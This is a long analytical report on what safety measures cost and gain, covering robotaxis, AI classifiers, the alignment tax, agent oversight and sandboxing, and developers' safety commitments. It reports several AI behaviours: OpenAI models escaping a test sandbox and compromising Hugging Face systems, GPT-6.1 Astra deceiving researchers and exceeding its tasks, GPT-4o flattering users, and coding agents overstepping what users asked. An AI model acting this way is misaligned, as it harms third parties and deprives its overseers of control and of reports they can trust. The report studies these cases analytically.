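The evidence does not establish that Waymo won because it was more careful than Cruise. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 89 involving Waymo's, but it had no mileage figures for Cruise and could not calculate its crash rate. These data therefore cannot show that Waymo's cars were safer. Waymo had also started earlier and had a richer parent, and GM had a car business competing for the same money. GM said it quit because of growing competition and the cost of expanding. A comparison of two firms cannot separate these explanations.

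Waymo has had safety failures too. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars and paused freeway rides after more than a dozen incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). The problem recurred after freeway rides resumed. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing three cars that had driven into a closure on Highway 101 and another that had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt on Highway 101. Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not have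 shown the problem.

The two cases show how much a regulator's power to stop a service can matter. Cruise's fines over the crash and its reporting came to about $2 million, which is trivial next to GM's investment. But losing its permits took its driverless cars off San Francisco's streets the same day, and two days later Cruise paused them in the rest of the country. CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers after a far more expensive failure, and no agency could have suspended it. The DMV treated Waymo more gently than Cruise, barring it from freeways but not from city streets. Waymo's crashes and near misses had been less serious, and the DMV had not accused it of misrepresenting them, so a company in its position has good reason to report problems promptly.

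A permit can also create a competitive advantage. A California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only driverless-car company with permission to deploy in the state, and a rival cannot buy that permission from a software vendor. But the advantage exists because California requires a permit for driverless cars, whereas a bank does not need one to launch a customer-service agent.

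## Measured costs and gains of safeguards in deployed AI systems

Serious crashes are so rare that Waymo needs many millions of miles of driving to measure its safety. The drawbacks of a safeguard in a chatbot or coding agent are much easier to measure, because the developer can run the same system with and without it. A safeguard can use extra computing power, refuse harmless requests, make the model worse at other tasks, or make someone wait for approval. In the best-documented case, safeguards now use little extra computing power and refuse few harmless requests. Waiting for approval can still be a large burden, so safeguards that replace it could save the most.

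### Screening conversations

Anthropic uses classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, to screen conversations with Claude for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

The first version of the classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or 19 more refusals. Anthropic reported that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of test attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

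*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version that needs much less computing. A simple check called a probe reads numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computing. A separate classifier, which uses more computing, looks at the conversation only if the probe finds something suspicious. Anthropic tested this system on live traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%, or $1 million for the company above.

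The research team also measured two designs that came in between:

| Design | Computing, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One stronger classifier for everything | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
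| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The table suggests a drop closer to a third, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues measured it the same way as the new one. The newest design refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

The reduction in computing is large and fairly certain, but the gain in protection is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

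A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. If refusals were spread evenly, someone who sends 20 requests a day would get one every 100 days. But the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemistry teacher is likely to see more refusals than a novelist.

Preventing a weapons attack mostly benefits people who are not Anthropic's customers, so few customers will pay extra for it, which makes the safeguard's cost important. Cunningham and colleagues write that the older version's computing costs and refusals limited its viability in real products. A company might accept a 1% increase in computing costs to protect its reputation, but a 24% increase would be hard to bear if rivals did not pay it too.

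### The alignment tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. The term became widely known through OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained on people's ratings of answers. This training made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the training.

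The same training made the model much more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When answers were supposed to come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. Training the largest version this way took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. The ratings rewarded following instructions as well as avoiding harm, so the gains can't be attributed to safety alone. But customers may be happy to pay for a model trained to do both.

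Larger models seem to lose less performance from safety training. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on standard tests but slightly raised large models' scores. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that this kind of training barely changed the model's average exam score, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

The tax reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took an open reasoning model and trained it on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples, one with a short, fixed thought before each refusal and one with long reasoning:

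| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding blunt refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding refusals with reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on blunt refusals made it very safe but less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. Training it on refusals that included reasoning lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of harmful questions. In another model, this second kind of training lowered accuracy by eight points on the one reasoning test reported and did not reduce harmful answers.

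These losses probably overstate what a careful developer would face. The blunt training took ten minutes, came after the model had finished learning to reason, and included no reasoning problems to maintain that skill. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the damage to safety examples that differ from the model's own writing. Rewriting the blunt refusals to match the model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on the originals, and the model was just as safe.

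*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. It aims to make the model safer without reducing its general ability by training on moderately difficult examples and rewarding answers that a program can verify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss. The size of the tax therefore seems to depend more on how crude the training is than on how safe the model becomes, although nobody has shown that the tax can always be eliminated.

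### What two minutes per action costs

Oversight can delay a model's release, and it also causes delay whenever an AI agent has to wait for a person. If the bank's agents take 1,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes checking each one, the review takes more than 33 hours a day, the work of over four full-time employees. If a classifier flags 5% of the actions and people check only those 50, the review takes 1 hour and 40 minutes. At $60 an hour, the bank saves $1,900 a day.

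It also misses more errors. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 actions are harmful and the classifier flags 8 of them. A careful reviewer stops 90% of the harmful actions she sees, and a careless one stops 60%.

| | Check all 1,000 carefully | Check all 1,000 carelessly | Check the 50 flagged carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewers per day | $2,000 | $2,000 | $100 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
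| Total cost if each does $200 of damage | $2,200 | $2,800 | $660 |
| Total cost if each does $5,000 of damage | $7,000 | $22,000 | $14,100 |

The classifier saves money compared with careful review of everything only if a harmful action does less than about $1,050 of damage. The damage from a clumsy email is well below that amount, but the damage from a deleted customer database is above it. The classifier is cheaper and safer than careless review of everything.

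How well human review works depends on how careful the reviewers are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked only 60% of these oversteps.

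In another group, an AI reviewer approved 8 harmless actions and left the other 10 to people, including all 7 that went too far. This group blocked 54% of the actions that went too far. Seeing fewer requests did not make people noticeably more careful, at least in a session of about 11 minutes. If the bank's reviewers stop 60% of the harmful actions they see, however few requests they review, 5.2 harmful actions a day get through with the classifier, compared with 4 under full review. The classifier then saves money as long as each harmful action that gets through does less than about $1,600 of damage.

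A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. It did worst, blocking about 40%. People chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. (Some of these approvals were harmless. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and nobody was spending real money.)

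### Limits in place of approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Most of the interruptions therefore didn't change what Claude Code did. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if that share were fine.

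Anthropic then added a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the operating system lets the agent change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent has to stop and ask only when it needs something outside those limits. Permission requests fell by 84%.

Suppose a sandbox cuts a task's permission requests from 50 to 8. At 15 seconds each, the programmer saves about ten minutes. She gains more from being able to leave while the agent works. If the agent stops for permission two minutes after she goes to lunch, it does nothing for the next hour. With the sandbox, it will often have finished by the time she returns.

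Sandboxing is the clearest way that oversight speeds up deployment. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, so fewer actions need a person's approval and the agent spends less time waiting. This corresponds to cutting λ in Choi's model, where better containment makes wider deployment worthwhile. A review committee takes time for every new case, whereas a sandbox takes time mostly during setup and works just as well when nobody is paying attention.

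Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need wider access don't work inside them. Auto mode is for people who would otherwise turn off permission requests. A classifier checks the riskier actions and lets routine ones through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

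Independent research gives the mechanism some support. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. More than half of the answers were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that participants were generally more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access.

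Wu and colleagues found no significant link between the safeguards developers had and the autonomy they gave their agents in any of 110 combinations of activity and safeguard. If safeguards were what persuaded developers to grant more autonomy, those who granted the most should also have had the most safeguards. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Of all the developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, and only 20% kept or audited logs of what their agents did. Many developers seem to grant autonomy because they have grown used to the agent, whether or not anything limits the damage it could do.

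### Fewer prompts, but how much more work?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work between a human instruction and the next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who dislike the tool rarely reach 750 sessions, so part of the difference may be a selection effect.

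The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, lasting at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though the median stayed at about 45 seconds. But long runs are not necessarily productive. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated software check to finish.

Counting permission requests can also be a misleading way to measure the time people spend on them. In Yan's experiment, automated review cut requests from 18 to 10 (44%), but the time people spent on them fell only from 142 seconds to 120 (about 16%), because the AI reviewer had removed the easy decisions and left the hard ones. If the same is true of sandboxes, an 84% cut in requests saves much less than 84% of that time.

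Jellyfish comes closer to measuring finished work because it linked records of Claude Code sessions to the code changes that teams accepted. The longest 0.1% of turns led to 11 times as many accepted changes per turn as the shortest 90%, and in most of them a person was involved for less than a third of the time. However, the long turns lasted around an hour and a half or more, compared with less than eight minutes for the short ones, so they produced no more accepted changes per minute of running time, and probably far fewer. The long turns may still be worthwhile if the programmer was doing something else in the meantime. People also choose which tasks to leave an agent alone with, so the comparison cannot show that less supervision caused the extra output.

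In Anthropic's internal data, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models were also improving over those months, which could explain both changes.

Developers' impressions can't settle the question either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment with early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. Today's agents are much better, but people may be no better at judging how much time the agents save.

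The most direct evidence on finished tasks comes from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers noticed that people supervising an agent tend to confirm its work, find the first mistake, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. They built a model that schedules checks to minimize expected total time, balancing interruptions against the work that must be redone when a mistake is caught late. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

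In that experiment, added oversight made the whole job faster, even counting the time people spent checking and repairing. The result depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If each step of a 30-step task has a 3% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 60%, so a check halfway through will often save a lot of rework. If the chance per step is 0.3%, 91% of tasks have no mistakes, and the same check mostly wastes time. A firm that wants oversight to save time will have to remove some checks as its agents become more reliable, while keeping those that guard against rare but severe errors.

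## What frontier developers gain and lose by spending on safety

Researchers can measure how an extra check affects an agent's performance on a 30-step task, but they can't compare the same AI company with and without a safety team. The evidence on whether a frontier developer benefits from spending on safety comes from a few episodes, mostly in 2026, in which a company gave something up for safety or conspicuously didn't.

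The answer depends a lot on what the money buys:

| Kind of spending | Examples | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reliability | Fewer invented answers, agents that stick to their task | Paying customers |
| Required safeguards | Filters, audits and published risk policies that buyers or governments demand | The developer, which keeps access to a market, and whoever the rule protects |
| Severe-risk work | Research on controlling very capable models, pauses in training | Mostly people who aren't customers |

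One project can fall into more than one row, and developers rarely publish how much they spend on each row. In May 2026, OpenAI partly separated these categories. It published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match Californian and EU rules, and left its older Preparedness Framework to cover what it does beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

### Customers reward the faults they notice

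The best evidence that safety spending benefits developers themselves is for reliability that customers can see, since people preferred InstructGPT to a model a hundred times its size. But customers don't always dislike serious faults.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update within days, after widespread mockery and complaints. OpenAI later explained that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it released the update because users in small-scale trials had seemed to like it. Given those trial results, a developer that spends on safety only where customers ask for it would have released the update too.

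### What the delays cost OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment during tests of their hacking ability and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full capabilities. Some of the harm fell on another company, which makes it an externality.

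OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

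The delays were short, though. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding that Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

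The monitoring is a more lasting cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. The 20% applies mainly to training and testing in which models use tools. If those workloads made up a quarter of a developer's computing, the monitoring would add 5% to the total. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI does not intend to pass this cost directly to customers, as one would expect if they aren't willing to pay for it.

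In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that in testing, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, its *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing releases.

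Shelving the model may not have been a sacrifice. Suppose a developer takes in $4 billion a month and a better model would raise that by 3%, so a month's delay costs $120 million. If releasing the faulty model carries a 5% chance of an incident that drives away $3 billion of business, the expected loss is $150 million, and the developer is better off waiting. If the chance is only 2%, the expected loss falls to $60 million, less than the cost of the delay.

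The delay probably cost OpenAI relatively little. It already had plenty of new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Business customers would also have noticed the faults, and few would want to pay for an agent that opens apps without permission. The timing was good politically too. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, with the industry under pressure to answer for how people could abuse its models.

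The August pause looks more like real severe-risk work, but even there OpenAI had its own research systems to protect.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that shifting the focus to safety would have a cost, but that it would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies are developing AI responsibly. That confidence benefits every US developer, including any that doesn't slow down. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had the same free-rider problem with their shared reputation.

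Anthropic drew a different lesson from the pause, arguing that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, earlier work on severe risks saves time later, much as advocates say governance does in ordinary firms. The idea is reasonable, but Axios also describes a string of recent security incidents reported by every major AI lab, so Anthropic may have had better safeguards or just less bad luck.

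### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the clearest case of a developer losing business over a safety limit. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

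On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related one.

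In court papers that Reuters reported in March, Anthropic's executives said that one partner had switched to a rival's model, eliminating more than $100 million in expected revenue, and that negotiations worth about $180 million with financial firms had been disrupted. The finance chief estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to give a high estimate, because it was asking a court to act quickly to prevent serious harm.

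Anthropic also gained users. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within about a day, and the company soon said that more than a million people were signing up daily. If 3% of them paid $20 a month for a year, each million sign-ups would bring in $7.2 million. Four weeks of a million sign-ups a day would then bring in about $200 million, the most that the lost contract could have paid. The 3% is a guess, and some of those people would have signed up anyway.

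This is better evidence than most, because Anthropic's reputation changed that weekend while Claude did not. It shows that some consumers will switch to a company that takes a public stand on how governments may use its product. But they were responding to a dramatic fight with a well-known opponent, and a safety team that quietly improves its tests for dangerous behaviour will not attract a million sign-ups a day.

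The dispute also shows that a large buyer can punish a developer for setting safety limits. The people the two limits protect, such as Americans the government might otherwise watch, weren't parties to the contract and had no way to pay Anthropic for refusing.

### What Anthropic's growth can and can't show

Anthropic, which repeatedly says it puts safety first, is the favourite example of those who argue that oversight is a competitive advantage. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing, so putting safety first has not ruined the company.

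A firm that buys Anthropic's very popular coding agent for its engineers may care about safety, the quality of the code, or both, and the figures don't show which. According to Anthropic's announcements, its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to over $30 billion in early April. In the example above, four weeks of sign-ups after the Pentagon dispute would account for just over 1% of that increase. Most of the rest must have come from businesses, and better models are a simpler explanation than a sudden interest in safety.

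A reputation for safety also can't easily explain the change in Anthropic's growth rate. Revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and opinions of the company's carefulness surely didn't change that much in three months.

Comparing Anthropic with its rivals doesn't help much in judging whether safety spending gives a developer a competitive advantage, since the companies also differ in products, funding, leadership and much else. A better test would be something like having similar customers choose between two equally good models, one from a developer with a better safety record. Nobody seems to have run such a test on frontier models.

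Anthropic's filing to go public, made in October 2026, deals with safety most concretely in its rules about control. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. For somebody buying shares, this is a risk, because the board could choose a slower and less profitable path and ordinary shareholders could not stop it. It could also be an asset if it makes the company's promises more believable to customers and staff. The share price can't separate the two, because nobody can buy the same company without the trust. (The trust's power is also less permanent than it sounds, as its terms can be amended.)

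Recruitment is probably the most underrated private return on safety spending. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Some researchers certainly care about safety, but the gap may also reflect OpenAI's larger workforce, which gave it more people to lose, and the rapid rise in the value of Anthropic's shares. If a reputation for safety does attract scarce researchers, it would be a competitive advantage, because a researcher who joins one developer can't also work for its rivals.

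### Grok grew anyway

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is a counter-example. From late December 2025, people on Musk's social network X asked Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which around 23,000 appeared to show children.

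Indonesia and Malaysia soon blocked Grok temporarily, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. X first limited image requests on its site to paying users. On 14 January, the day California announced its investigation, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. When Reuters reporters later tried 55 requests, Grok still produced sexualised images for 45.

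xAI's business did fine in the short run. Reuters, citing the analytics firm Apptopia, reported that Grok's share of US chatbot use rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. xAI announced $20 billion in new funding on 6 January, during the scandal. In February, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion.

Each of these facts is weaker evidence than it seems. Investors must have agreed to most of the funding before the scandal peaked. Musk controlled both sides of the SpaceX deal, so no independent buyer set the price. X promotes Grok heavily to its users, and Grok's share might have risen further without the scandal. Investigations can also take years to end in a fine, which under British law can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

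Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that carelessness reliably hurts a developer in the market. Most of the victims were not customers, and some customers wanted what the safeguard would have blocked, so it would have made the product worse for them. Other developers already had filters against such content, so the technology wasn't the obstacle. To the extent that xAI responded, it was to the prospect of governments shutting off its product or fining it, the same pattern as with Cruise's permits.

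### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Because the returns on severe-risk work are so poor, much of it rests on voluntary commitments, and several developers have made theirs conditional. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its own safeguards would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection.

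Critics saw this clause as permission for OpenAI to lower its safety standards to match those of the least careful company. Fortune (2025) lists the clause among the main objections to the framework and names Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as a critic. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and it would be making that judgment under pressure.

There is still a decent argument for such clauses, based partly on deterrence. Suppose a developer could drop its safeguards and take $300 million a year in sales from a more cautious rival, but would face $50 million a year in extra lawsuit costs. If the rival never responds, the developer gains $250 million a year. If the rival drops its own safeguards after a month, the developer gains only $25 million in sales, which is less than the lawsuits cost. A credible threat to match can therefore keep both companies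 careful.

This arrangement works only if each company can see what the other is doing. A company that wrongly suspects its rival of cutting corners will cut its own, and the rival will then do the same. The arrangement also doesn't protect safeguards that both companies would willingly drop. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment helps with the first problem, but its clause covers only systems that a rival has released, and the summer's incident happened during internal testing.

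In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more dangerous models unless adequate safeguards were ready. According to TIME, it now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors were "blazing ahead".

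Kaplan's argument follows the race model and is hard to fault on its own terms. If five companies are about to build something dangerous and one stops, the other four will still build it. But Anthropic's old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what other companies did, and it lasted less than three years. In its place, Anthropic promised more openness, with regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

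Anthropic weakened the pause commitment in its scaling policy in the same week that it defied the Pentagon. Customers rushed to sign up because of the Pentagon dispute, and they did not visibly leave in large numbers over the weaker commitment. The two effects cannot be separated in the revenue figures, but very few buyers probably knew the policy had changed.

### Were the promises kept?

OpenAI made the best-known spending promise in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to "superalignment", research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat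 to shiny products".

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge to give the team 20% of its 2023 computing capacity, the team's share would have shrunk as total capacity grew. If the company had 100 units in 2023, the team was due 20. Once total capacity reached 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2% of it.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, using only what each company had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security could score zero by not describing it, so these scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. But outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has kept its promises, which is a reason not to rely on unverified promises.

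Some rules have changed so much that it is hard to say whether a company kept them. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated that it could deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. Eighteen months later it released a model rated "Critical". The old rating counted safeguards, whereas the new one measures only the model's capabilities, so a very capable model with excellent safeguards might have passed under either policy. But OpenAI has replaced a fixed ceiling with its leadership's judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

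In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to argue that competition tends to reduce the authority of ethics teams, even where the teams formally remain. This mechanism is plausible and fits what happened to OpenAI's superalignment team. But all four companies face fierce competition and had well-known controversies, so the study can't compare them with a firm that faced less competition or controversy.

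The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but finds little evidence on how well most such measures work in practice. Developers also know far more about their own systems than outsiders do. An investor or customer who wanted to reward the safest company would therefore struggle to identify it.

### The race to the top

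Dario Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which one developer adopts a safety practice and shows that it can still compete. Employees, customers and officials then ask its rivals why they don't do the same, and the rivals copy it. The first developer loses any competitive edge the practice gave it, but Amodei sees getting rivals to copy the practice as the goal.

Safety frameworks went from one company's voluntary practice to a legal requirement in about two years. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish them.

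More expensive practices have also spread. Anthropic introduced its strongest safeguards against biological and chemical weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI announced comparable protections for ChatGPT's agent in July. When Altman endorsed "pacing" in September 2026, Bloomberg noted that he was echoing Amodei's language.

Some critics doubt that imitation led developers to adopt similar safety measures. The British government asked developers to publish safety policies before its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, so OpenAI might have written one without Anthropic's example. Similarly, two companies whose models reached a dangerous level in the same few months would both have needed safeguards anyway.

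Others think that only the inexpensive parts of a safety practice spread between developers. Publishing a framework costs a few salaries, but keeping a promise to stop training could cost billions, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when stopping started to look like a real possibility. Developers can also copy each other in weakening their commitments, as the conditional clauses in their frameworks allow.

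The most basic objection is that a safety-minded developer has to build frontier models to have any influence, which speeds up the race. Amodei replies that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have careful companies at the front. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without Anthropic. If its rivals would have moved just as fast, Anthropic gained its influence while doing little to speed up the race. If its models pushed OpenAI to release earlier, the benefits of the safety frameworks have to outweigh the harm from that acceleration. There is little evidence on either point, and people tend to judge by how much they trust the company.

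The race to the top on safety seems real for practices that outsiders can see and that cost at most a few per cent of revenue. Nobody has yet shown that it can sustain a long pause.

### What would change the sums

Reliability that buyers can see needs the least outside support because developers will pay for it anyway. Buyers could still get more of it by publishing comparable test results, much as crash ratings led to safer cars.

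Developers tend to spend more on required safeguards when the penalties are larger and they are more likely to be caught. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. The European law therefore gives a developer of that size more financial reason to pay attention. Governments can also ask for restraint without a law. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access one customer at a time. Such a request could shift sales to rivals that don't receive one.

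Severe-risk work is where outside incentives matter most, and where each of them has an awkward limit.

**Liability** makes a developer pay for harm to others. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability law that treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving negligence. That should help with ordinary-sized accidents, but it works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, and a safeguard costing $400 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society an expected $1 billion a year but save the developer only $250 million, so even a fully liable developer won't buy it.

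In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that the developer would pay for the risk while it still could. The Hugging Face incident might qualify. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by factors of a hundred or more.

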